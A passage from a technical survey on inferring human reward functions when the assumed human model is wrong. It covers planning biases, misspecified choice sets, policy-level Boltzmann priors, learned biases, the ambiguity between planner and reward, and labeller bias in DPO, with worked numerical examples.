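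In the test with people, ten participants played the landing game, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate their pooled play. The participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the landing pad's position using human models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitation policy. The closer the model was to the imitation policy, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

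In all these tests, the reward function had only one unknown number. The human test also moved the assumed model along a single path towards a stand-in for the players, so it could not show whether a different small error in the model would have done much more harm. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and warn that anyone relying on the bound there might get a very bad reward function without knowing it.

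### A demonstrator with a slightly wrong goal

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for one kind of imperfect demonstrator. The learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, to find a reward function that also works in the other available environments. The reward is linear in known features, and the expert normally maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as in the causal entropy model.

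An extension covers an expert who behaves as if she had slightly different feature weights, the same ones in every environment. Let ε be the most value she loses in any of the available environments, judged by the true reward function with the entropy bonus included. After an initial period of data collection, the value lost by a policy trained on the learned reward is, with high probability, at most a constant multiple of

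estimation error + ε

When the learner chooses the environments as Villin and colleagues propose, the estimation error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, but ε does not fall. With unlimited data, the learner recovers the weights the expert acts on and reproduces her behaviour in those environments, including her shortfall. A new environment can add further error if it depends on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

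The assumption is stronger than a limit on how much value the expert loses. The careless walker might lose only a little value on a short walkway, but the result applies to her only if some nearby set of weights would make a person slip exactly as she does. Something like this assumption is unavoidable. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the noisily rational model keeps the reward error within ε if and only if the demonstrator always behaves as a noisily rational person would with some reward function within ε of her own.

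The weights also have to be very close to the true ones. The largest permitted difference is 1/(ηBH(H + 1)), where H is the number of steps, B limits the size of the features and η plays the role of β. Villin and colleagues' experiments used H = 100, η = 20 and B = 1, so the permitted difference is about 0.000005, while the weights can have a total size of up to 1. The experts in those experiments had the correct weights, so the results do not show how well the method works when an expert's weights are incorrect.

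Using the wrong η is equivalent to rescaling the weights, so it counts as a difference in weights, and its contribution to the loss grows with the square of the mismatch. A wrong β is harmless in Skalse and Abate's analysis, but they compare only how policies rank under the reward itself. Villin and colleagues add an entropy bonus of fixed size, so the scale of the reward matters too.

### Assumptions that decide between the results

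The pessimistic and optimistic theorems do not contradict each other. They differ partly in which reward functions they allow. If shaping can change the reward function without changing behaviour, the log-probability of every action is flat in some direction and c is zero. Hong and colleagues' assumptions therefore rule out the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's results about discounting and dynamics depend on.

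The error in the inferred reward can depend heavily on which rewards the learner considers possible. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a waypoint worth 1, one step away, and a goal worth 2, ten steps away. Her discount factor is 0.98, the learner assumes 0.99, and both have β = 1. If the goal's value is the only unknown, the learner infers 1.82, which is nearly right. If any transition could have a reward of any size, the same choices are also consistent with a bonus of 10 for entering some unrelated state.

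Long delays weaken even the favourable case. If the goal is 100 steps away and worth 10, the learner infers that it is worth 3.65. Restricting the candidate reward functions helps only if the true one is among them, which Skalse and Abate give as the main difficulty with this approach.

The choice of distance also matters. In the example of two answers that differ by 0.01, reversing the preference gives the largest possible STARC distance but a squared error of only 0.0004 in the gap. If β is known and the reward has meaningful units, the squared error is the relevant measure, because a gap of 0.01 is then unimportant. If β is unknown, the behaviour might come from a clumsy person with a strong preference, and reversing that preference could be a serious error.

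The theorems also rest on different assumptions about the demonstrator's errors. Skalse and Abate allow any small deviation from the model, including one that makes the behaviour look as if it came from a different reward function. Hong and colleagues' linear bound applies only to policies that respond smoothly to the reward, and Villin and colleagues' result applies only to errors that amount to a slight change of goal. Data from ten players of a landing game are not enough to show which of these assumptions fits people.

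## Models of consistent human error

A researcher can build a person's consistent errors into the human model. The learner then looks for the reward function that would lead someone with those errors to behave as the person did.

### Biases in planning

A planning algorithm values a state by the best that can follow from it. It starts with a value of zero for every state and repeats a step called the Bellman update:

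V(s) ← maxₐ Σ P(s′|s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) )

P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and the sum is over the possible next states. After one round, V(s) is the best reward available in a single step. After two rounds it covers two steps, and with more rounds it converges to the value of acting optimally. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model biased people by changing one part of this update at a time.

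| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Short horizon | Stop after h rounds, so rewards more than h steps away count for nothing |
| Steep discounting | Use a smaller γ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace r + γV with (r + V)/(1 + kV), which discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |
| Optimism or pessimism | Raise or lower the probability of good outcomes |
| Illusion of control | Raise every probability to the power n and rescale, so likely outcomes seem likelier |
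| Loss aversion | Replace r with a function that exaggerates losses |
| Extremal bias | Value a trajectory by its highest reward instead of the sum |

For optimism, the person plans with distorted probabilities

P̃(s′|s, a) ∝ P(s′|s, a) · exp( ω(r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) )

where a positive ω describes an optimist and a negative ω a pessimist. Offered an even gamble between winning and losing 1 unit, an optimist with ω = 1 acts as if the chance of winning were 88%.

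Loss aversion can be modelled by counting a gain of r as log(1 + r) and a loss of r as −c · log(1 + r). If c = 2, a gamble with an even chance of winning 10 or losing 5 has a gain that counts as 2.4 and a loss that counts as −3.6. A person with this bias therefore turns down the gamble, even though it is worth 2.5 on average. A learner that does not model the bias infers that losing 5 matters more to her than winning 10.

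Short-sightedness can mislead a learner even more. Suppose a walker lives two steps from a café, worth 1 to her, and six steps from a restaurant worth θ, which could be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. She plans only four steps ahead, so she never considers the restaurant and goes to the café every day. The learner's model assumes that she plans over the whole map and is noisily rational with β = 1. Without discounting, this model gives a probability of σ(1 − θ) that she chooses the café.

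| Value of the restaurant | Before any visit | After one café visit | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 44% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 13% |
| 2 | 20% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 20% | 7% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 20% | 3% | 0.0001% |

If the restaurant is worth 4, the learner assigns that true value a probability of one in a million after five visits to the café. A learner that modelled her horizon correctly would have left every row at 20%, because she would go to the café whatever the restaurant was worth.

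### When a known bias is informative

Suppose the restaurant is known to be worth 4 and the café is worth either 0 or 1. A far-sighted walker goes to the restaurant in both cases, so her route doesn't depend on the café's value. A short-sighted walker heads for the café only if it is worth 1. A learner that knows how far ahead she plans can therefore infer the café's value from her route, which it could not do from a better planner's.

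Chan and colleagues found this effect repeatedly in simulations. They scored each inference by its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. In the café example, the loss starts at log 5, or 1.6, and rises to 13.8 after five visits.

The first experiments used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew the type and strength of each person's bias. With 30-step trajectories, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. Optimism with ω = 3.16 gave the best results, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1. Values of n below 1 actually describe the opposite of that illusion, and at 0.1 the person treats all possible outcomes as almost equally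 likely. Extreme strengths often made inference worse. The results were similar on a small grid with slippery ice and holes.

In a simulated driving task, the learner gained information when the driver's behaviour depended on her reward function. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four candidate reward functions, and the learner's log loss was 1.383, barely below the 1.386 of a learner with no data. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The log loss fell to 0.690, about what remains after narrowing four equally likely candidates to two.

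Biased choices can reveal more about a person's reward function than error-free choices, but so can choices with ordinary random noise. Chan and colleagues proved that in some tasks a noisily rational person's choice probabilities identify the reward function exactly, while a rational person's choices reveal nothing, because only the noisy choices vary with the size of the difference in reward between options. A bias is useful when it makes people with different goals behave differently, and real biases don't necessarily do this.

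Wrongly assuming that people had no systematic bias did far more harm than the bias itself, and this harm greatly exceeded the differences between one bias and another. When the learner modelled every person as noisily rational with β = 10, its log loss could be worse than if it had ignored the data. Part of the harm probably comes from the high β, since Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. In the café example, assuming β = 0.1 would leave the restaurant's true value with a probability of 11% after five visits instead of one in a million.

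A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength gave much better inferences than a model of noisy rationality. So did confusing a short horizon with steep discounting. However, learning more from a biased person than from a rational one required a precise model. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching people to demonstrate short-sightedly, but all their demonstrators were simulated. A person who only partly followed the instruction would leave the learner with the wrong model.

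### Options the person never considered

A person can plan well and still mislead a learner that is wrong about which options she considered. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the robot knew that she had seen only one pack, it would infer nothing about her tastes, because her purchase would have a probability of 1 under every reward function.

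Freedman and colleagues classify mismatches between the options a learner assumes a person has and her real options by how the two sets differ and whether the best option in either set was open to her. They tested five classes of mismatch on four grids containing lava and a goal, with 24 cases in each class. The simulated person gave the best demonstration available to her, and the learner inferred her preferences about lava and each extra step. They measured regret as the value lost compared with a learner that knows her real options, so it can be negative.

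| Assumed options | Was the best option open to her? | Mean regret | Typical effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 | Too confident |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 | Too unsure |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 | Too confident |
| Too many | No | 0.228 | Too unsure |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 | Mixed |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real set with the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret if the person would choose the same thing from either set. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average regret is zero when both orders are equally likely.

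The last row contains the worst failures, with regret as high as 24.7, although the median was zero. Only in this class can the person's choice be the worst of all the options the learner assumes she had. In one case, the person had two paths available, both long and crossing a lot of lava, and she took the slightly better one. The learner compared it only with shorter, safer paths that were unavailable to her, and inferred that she liked both lava and long paths.

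Less contrived mistakes also harmed learning. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, because people tend to read "goal" as the place to finish. The best path avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so she demonstrated a long path through lava instead. The learner treated the safer path as one she had rejected, and its regret was 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise assuming a large set of options, since this makes the worst class less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, advise the opposite. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee but cannot keep the cup upright however hard she tries. If the robot assumes she could have shown it any motion, including ones that spill nothing, it infers she wants to spill some coffee.

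When a person always picks her best available option, a robot that assumes she had more options than she did can provably become certain of the wrong reward function, whereas one that assumes she had fewer will, at worst, learn nothing.

The advice should depend on whether the best behaviour was within the person's reach. When it was, extra options did no measurable harm in Freedman and colleagues' tests, but their apparent benefit of 0.04 was tiny compared with the standard deviation of 0.49. When the best behaviour was out of reach, as it is for a novice with a joystick, extra options were harmful on average.

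The two papers also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that assuming too many options makes the robot overconfident, whereas the table shows the reverse. Noise can account for the difference. If a person never errs, each added option can only rule out reward functions, but if her choices are noisy, an added option can also make the learner less confident. Suppose a shopper buys a mid-priced pack, each step up in price is worth either 1 or −1 to her, and β = 1. If the only alternative was a cheaper pack, the learner becomes 73% confident that she likes paying more. If a more expensive pack was also on the shelf, the two alternatives cancel out and the learner's confidence stays at 50%.

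Jonnavittula and Losey build a small set from the demonstrations themselves and noisier or simpler versions of each. One kind of alteration imitates slips of the joystick. The robot then applies the noisily rational model to this set. Shakier motions spill more coffee than the person did, so her demonstration now looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright. They report that this approach inferred people's aims better than existing methods in simulations and a user study. But the inference depends on which alterations the designer chooses. Random slips also make a motion jerkier and longer, so the robot may wrongly infer that the person cares about smoothness and speed.

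People try to teach the task well, so waiting for them to reveal their own limits would take too long. If a person with β = 5 can either tilt the cup or flip it over, the chance that she flips it even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

### Choosing a policy instead of a path

Many consistent errors are habits, and a researcher may not know in advance which habit a person has. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. B is the best, but she takes A four days running. The noisily rational model, applied to each day's walk, still predicts B for the fifth day, because in that model earlier actions do not help to predict the next one once we know the current state. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the model's exponential rule to whole policies instead:

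p(π) ∝ exp( β J(π) )

where J(π) is the value of policy π. A person draws one policy and keeps to it. This distribution serves as a prior, and each observed action raises the probability of the policies that make it likely. The prediction for the next action averages over the policies that remain plausible:

P(a | s, history) = ∫ π(a|s) · p(π | history) dπ

A simpler version of the route example shows the effect. Suppose routes A, B and C give daily rewards of 1, 2 and 0, β = 1, and only three policies are possible. The policies take A, B and C respectively on 90% of days, and each of the other two routes on 5%. If J is the average daily reward, its values for the three policies are 1, 1.85 and 0.15, so their prior probabilities are 27%, 62% and 11%.

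| Days on which she took A | Probability of A the next day: noisily rational walks | Probability of A the next day: policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 28% |
| 1 | 24% | 79% |
| 4 | 24% | 90% |

For larger tasks, nobody can list the policies, because a policy has a set of probabilities for every state. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers, z, and outputs action probabilities. Each fixed z defines one policy, so drawing z at random draws a policy. They train the network to maximise

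E[ β J(π) ] + H(q)

where q is the distribution of policies that the network produces and H is its entropy. The first term favours policies with high returns and the second favours variety. Reinforcement learning handles the first. The entropy is too hard to compute directly, so a second network learns to tell the generated policies from a very varied reference set, and its scores provide an estimate. The reference set consists mainly of policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, which builds in the assumption that people are consistent.

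To predict a person's next move, they drew 50,000 policies from the trained network, recorded a trajectory from each, and trained a sequence model to predict the next action from everything before it.

In Overcooked, two players cook and deliver soup together. On recordings of people playing the game in three kitchen layouts, the noisily rational model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution started each three-minute game with no human data, but it predicted players' actions nearly as well as a behaviour-cloning model trained on other people's games.

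The comparison with chance needs qualifying, because most recorded actions were standing still. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those out, the noisily rational model did better, but still worse than the other two. The policy distribution was then slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning. A version without information about the reward had seemed to predict well, but only because it kept predicting that players would stand still.

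They also trained artificial partners for the game and tested them with a simulated human player trained on recorded games. Partners trained with the policy distribution consistently scored higher than those trained with the noisily rational model. Partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did little better than those that could not, so the test gives no clear evidence that adapting to a player's habits helped.

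The reward was known in all these experiments, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work, though they expect a better model of behaviour to lead to better inferences. In the route example, suppose the learner doesn't know whether A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, or the other way round. After four days on route A, the noisily rational model favours A being worth more by 55 to 1, because it treats the days as four separate decisions. Under the policy distribution the odds are only 2.3 to 1, because four days of the same habit count as little more than one decision. The learner is then less likely to mistake a habit for a preference, but more days on the same route will never settle which route is worth more.

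### Learning the bias from demonstrations

Another approach is to let a neural network learn how a person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, treat a person as a planner, a function that turns a map and a reward function into a policy. If the planner could be any function, then for every reward function some planner would produce the observed behaviour, so the approach needs further assumptions.

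Both algorithms assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. Algorithm 1 also requires some tasks where the researcher knows the person's reward function. It trains the network to reproduce her behaviour on those tasks, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward on the remaining tasks until the network's output matches her behaviour there.

Algorithm 2 does not need known rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then uses the network to make an initial estimate of the rewards. Finally, it adjusts the network and the rewards together.

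Shah and colleagues tested both on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some people had a short horizon, and others were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Two kinds discounted hyperbolically, which makes preferences change with time. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 on day 30. A naive discounter doesn't foresee this change, so she stops at a small reward on the way to a large one. A sophisticated discounter foresees it and takes a longer, riskier route to avoid temptation. A learner could mistake this detour for dislike of the small reward.

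Each kind of person came in two versions, one of which also made the random errors of the noisily rational model. The score is the true reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisily rational | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
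| Short horizon | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Noisy, otherwise optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy, short horizon | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 |
| Noisy, overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all twelve kinds | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the planner did better on average than either fixed assumption, largely because each assumption failed badly on some demonstrators. The gains over the better of the two assumptions were usually small, except with noisy hyperbolic discounters, where Algorithm 1 gained more than 20 points. Algorithm 1 did worse than the better assumption with overconfident demonstrators, noisy or not, even though it had 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards to learn from.

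All four columns use the same kind of neural network for planning, which isolates the effect of the assumption but lowers every method's score. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with a nearly exact planning calculation and assumed a near-optimal person, the score for optimal demonstrators rose to 98.1. The same calculation scored between 96 and 99 for every noise-free bias except the short horizon (87.5), although it modelled none of the biases. So for these people, approximate planning lowered the score more than ignoring the bias did. With noisy but otherwise optimal people, the calculation's score fell to 8.7.

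Ignoring a bias did so little harm partly because of the task. Shah and colleagues suggest that a planner can score well by finding the best square and staying there, and most noise-free demonstrators ended up on that square. Using the wrong model might have done more harm in a task that required the learner to weigh several goals against each other.

Algorithm 2 depended on starting from an optimal planner. Without that start, the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum, but the model predicted people's moves on new maps better than Algorithm 2 did, for instance 72% of an optimal person's moves compared with 64%. A model can therefore predict behaviour well even when its reward function is almost worthless, which is a reason for caution about Laidlaw and Dragan's expectation.

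### Demonstrators who are still learning

The biases above stay the same throughout the data, whereas a beginner's errors may be just as consistent at first and then fade. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that has access to such a person's choices but not to the rewards she receives. An example is a film service whose user is still finding out what she enjoys. The results are theoretical and depend on how the person learns.

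In the first model, the person's average shortfall from the best option tends to zero as she makes more choices. A predictor can then do nearly as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total shortfall exceeds hers by at most 1.

But the predictor cannot learn how much she likes the other options. A viewer who has watched only thrillers may dislike everything else or enjoy all genres equally, and both explanations fit her choices perfectly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, for any prediction method, there are learners for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of choices.

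In the second model, she is noisily rational about her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates converge to the truth. The predictor records the share p(a) of her choices that went to each option a and estimates

R(a) = (1/β) · ( log p(a) − average of log p over all options )

up to a constant. Suppose a viewer with β = 1 picks thrillers and comedies equally often for her first 100 films, then realises that thrillers are better by 1 unit. On average, the predictor's estimate of the gap is about 0.47 after 200 films, 0.89 after 1,000 and 0.99 after 10,000. Her early mistakes remain in the data, but they make up a shrinking share of it.

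The general guarantee is weaker for options she rarely chooses, because the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the smallest choice probability. A similar result holds for tasks with many states, if errors count for less in states she seldom visits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method can also guarantee a small Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and true noisily rational policies, but this is still an open question.

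These guarantees assume that practice eventually corrects the person's estimates. If the viewer always overrates thrillers by half a unit, however many she watches, the predictor's estimate of the gap will settle at 1.5.

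## Whether a shared bias can be told apart from a preference

A viewer who overrates thrillers by half a unit makes the same choices as an unbiased viewer who likes them half a unit more. A good recommendation service should treat the two differently, because the biased viewer would be happier with fewer thrillers than she picks. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish such people without an assumption from another source.

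### Many explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann's first premise is that behaviour has two unknown causes: a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. A pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π. So that missing data is not part of the problem, they assume that the observer knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every state.

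The second premise is that many pairs of planner and reward function explain the same policy π. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always returns π, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

| Planner | Reward function | Implied description of the person |
|---|---|---|
| p, the intended planner | R, the intended reward | Pursues R with ordinary human failings |
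| −p, which plans as p would for the opposite reward | −R | Wants the opposite of R and plans backwards |
| Indifferent: returns π for any reward | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Gets the worst result at every step |

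Observing a person in more environments does not resolve this ambiguity, because someone with −p and −R behaves like someone with p and R in every environment. Some other ambiguities about rewards can be resolved by observing an optimal person in enough different environments.

The possible damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a system does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose a system must give answer A or answer B, and each is worth between −1 and 1. If it always gives A, it loses 2 when A is worth −1 and B is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most 1, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

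One objection to the first premise is that people may not have a fixed reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. But the lack of a stable reward function would only make it harder to infer one from behaviour.

A more natural objection is that most of these planners are absurd. But calling a planner absurd is already an assumption about planners. The probability of the behaviour under a given reward function is

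P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner.

### Whether simplicity selects the intended pair

Researchers usually exclude absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's third premise is that this preference does not select the intended pair. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, and argue as follows:

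1. A program for any pair that explains π becomes a program for π with a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward function.
2. A program for π becomes a program for the indifferent, greedy or anti-greedy pair with another short addition. For the greedy pair, the addition is a rule that takes the highest-reward action and a reward of 1 for any action that matches π.
3. So each of these three pairs is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair that explains π, whatever that pair is.

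The intended pair and its negative also have similar lengths, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs.

The argument allows for the possibility that a person's brain really does contain a planner and a reward function, and that the shortest program for her behaviour uses both. The greedy pair can include that whole program, use it to work out what she does, and assign a reward of 1 to whatever that is.

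The choice of programming language is a more serious weakness. Someone could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the intended pair and every other pair requires a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this. Their result depends on a language in which the additions are short, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

Even a slightly longer program can be much less probable, because the usual simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit. If the minus signs add three bits, the intended pair is eight times as probable as its negative. A later online post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, no observation ever changes their relative probability. This limit is harmless if people want only predictions, but a system that acts on the reward function needs the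 right one.

Even so, odds of eight to one would be enough for a system that maximises expected reward to act on R rather than −R. Its expected reward would be 8/9 of R minus 1/9 of R, or 7/9 of R, so it would act as if R were certain. The negative pair is therefore a threat only if planning backwards has as short a description in the language as planning forwards.

The other pairs are harder to dismiss. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex than these. If it needs 100 extra bits, a simplicity prior makes it about 10³⁰ times less probable. Of the simpler pairs, the indifferent one gives no guidance and the greedy one rewards copying the person. If greedy planning takes fewer bits to describe than its opposite, a system that relies on simplicity will learn to imitate the person, including her mistakes.

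The argument for the conjecture is qualitative and rests on the fact that the intended pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the policy already includes what each person would pay, so the experiment shows that human behaviour is complex, not that the intended pair is more complex than the behaviour.

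Evidence that people disagree about what counts as irrational is more relevant, since knowing the policy doesn't settle such disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. The intended pair must therefore include information that the policy lacks. The amount is unclear and may be small, since choosing one of a thousand reasonable versions takes only ten bits. The main conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the intended pair were as simple as the greedy one, simplicity would give no reason to prefer it.

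Other measures of simplicity do not help much. If running time counts as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each of the three degenerate pairs has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude those three pairs, but not the negative of the intended pair or a pair whose planner is indifferent in some states and greedy in others.

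An observer might do better by looking at how a person reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want the money, or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's confidence convinces her that she will probably lose, she wants him to win. To tell these cases apart, the observer has to know which quantities in her head represent the cards and which represent Bob, and working that out for a human brain is another hard problem.

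People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them, and they hope that a small set will be enough that the rest can be inferred from data.

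### The undetermined number in preference labels

Preference labels leave the same kind of ambiguity, but usually much less of it because researchers assume a specific human model. In the two-answer example, labellers with a bias of 1.5 units towards length choose A 38% of the time. Unbiased labellers would do the same if length were worth 1.5 units to the people the system serves.

| True value of B's extra length | Labellers' shared bias towards length | True gap, A minus B | Probability of choosing A |
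|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

Labelling more pairs does not help tell a shared bias apart from a preference, because the labels depend only on the sum of the first two columns when one answer is longer, and on neither column when both answers are equally long.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, worked out exactly what labels can settle when labellers differ in their biases. Their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, gives each labeller k a number θ_k, which she adds to any response with a chosen attribute, such as being long. The probability that she prefers y₁ to y₂ is

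σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) + θ_k (δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)) )

where δ is 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 otherwise. Their theorem describes every combination of rewards and biases that fits the labels best. Given one best fit, and provided that the labellers are connected in a sense explained below, the others are exactly those of the form

r + cδ + h and θ_k − c for every labeller k

Here c can be any number, and h can be any function that is equal for the two responses in each compared pair. We can't recover h from the labels, because they depend only on differences within a pair. Subtracting c from every labeller's bias shifts the mean bias but leaves the differences between labellers unchanged, so the labels determine those differences but not the mean.

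Suppose Ann chooses A over the longer B 38% of the time and Ben chooses it 62% of the time. These figures correspond to perceived gaps of −0.5 and 0.5. The true gap is the same for both, so their biases toward length must differ by 1. Ann's bias could be 1.5 and Ben's 0.5, with a true gap of 1, or Ann's could be 0.5 and Ben's −0.5, with no true gap.

The comparison works only because Ann and Ben judged the same pair. If Ben had judged a different pair, C and D, the difference in their percentages might have come from the answers. If a third labeller judged both pairs, comparing her with Ann on the first and with Ben on the second would give the difference between Ann and Ben.

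Ferrara and colleagues call two labellers linked if they judged at least one pair in common in which only one response has the attribute. The pool is connected if a chain of links joins every labeller to every other. If the pool splits into separate groups, each group has its own undetermined mean bias. A labeller who never judges a pair that differs in the attribute provides no information about her bias. In all the datasets Ferrara and colleagues used, assigning labellers to pairs at random produced a connected pool.

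The undetermined mean can have a large effect on the trained policy. Moving c units from bias to reward leaves the probability of every label unchanged, but it multiplies the policy's odds of giving a response with the attribute, rather than its counterpart without it, by exp(c/λ), where λ is the penalty weight. With c = 1.5 and λ = 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of about 3.3 million.

Ferrara and colleagues describe two ways to choose c. One keeps the rate at which the reference policy produces the attribute, including any existing bias. The other sets a target, such as equal rates for two groups. They call this choice a normative decision, since it depends on what the attribute ought to be worth. Most people would say that a name at the end of an answer that suggests the writer's gender should be worth nothing. Length is harder to judge, because a longer answer is sometimes better.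 Ordinary DPO also involves this choice, because it sets every labeller's bias to zero.

### Known rewards and near-optimal people

A researcher who already knows the reward in some tasks can measure the bias there and apply that estimate to other tasks. Labellers could compare answers with padded versions that add nothing. If they choose the padded version 82% of the time, their bias towards length is 1.5. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest estimating the shared level from a small set of judgments by labellers known to be unbiased. In the example, such labellers would choose A 73% of the time, and comparing them with the rest would show the bias of 1.5.

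Both approaches assume that someone has already decided what counts as padding or as an unbiased labeller. The first also assumes that people err in the same way when the reward is unknown as when it is known. The algorithm by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues that trains on known rewards assumes this too, and their simulated people satisfied the assumption by design.

Their other algorithm assumes that people are close to optimal. This excludes the negative of the intended pair, in which the person does very badly by her own reward function, but not the greedy pair, in which she never makes a mistake. Excluding the greedy pair requires restricting the reward function, for instance to a weighted sum of a few features.

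Assuming that labellers are near-optimal can favour the wrong explanation when they are biased. If the labellers are biased towards length by 1.5 units, 62% of their labels are wrong, compared with only 38% if length is really worth 1.5 units. A researcher who prefers the explanation with fewer mistakes will conclude that length is valuable, whether or not it is.

### Choices under uncertainty

Uncertain decisions can reveal more about a person's preferences than clear-cut ones. Almost any doctor would treat a patient who is certainly having a heart attack and send home one who certainly isn't, but doctors with different priorities disagree about the doubtful cases. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, used such cases to infer how people weigh one kind of mistake against another, a problem called inverse decision theory.

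Let q be the probability that a patient is having a heart attack, given what the doctor has observed. Let c be the cost of an unnecessary treatment and 1 − c the cost of a missed heart attack. Treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when

c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c

A doctor who treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least 20% therefore has c = 0.2, so she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

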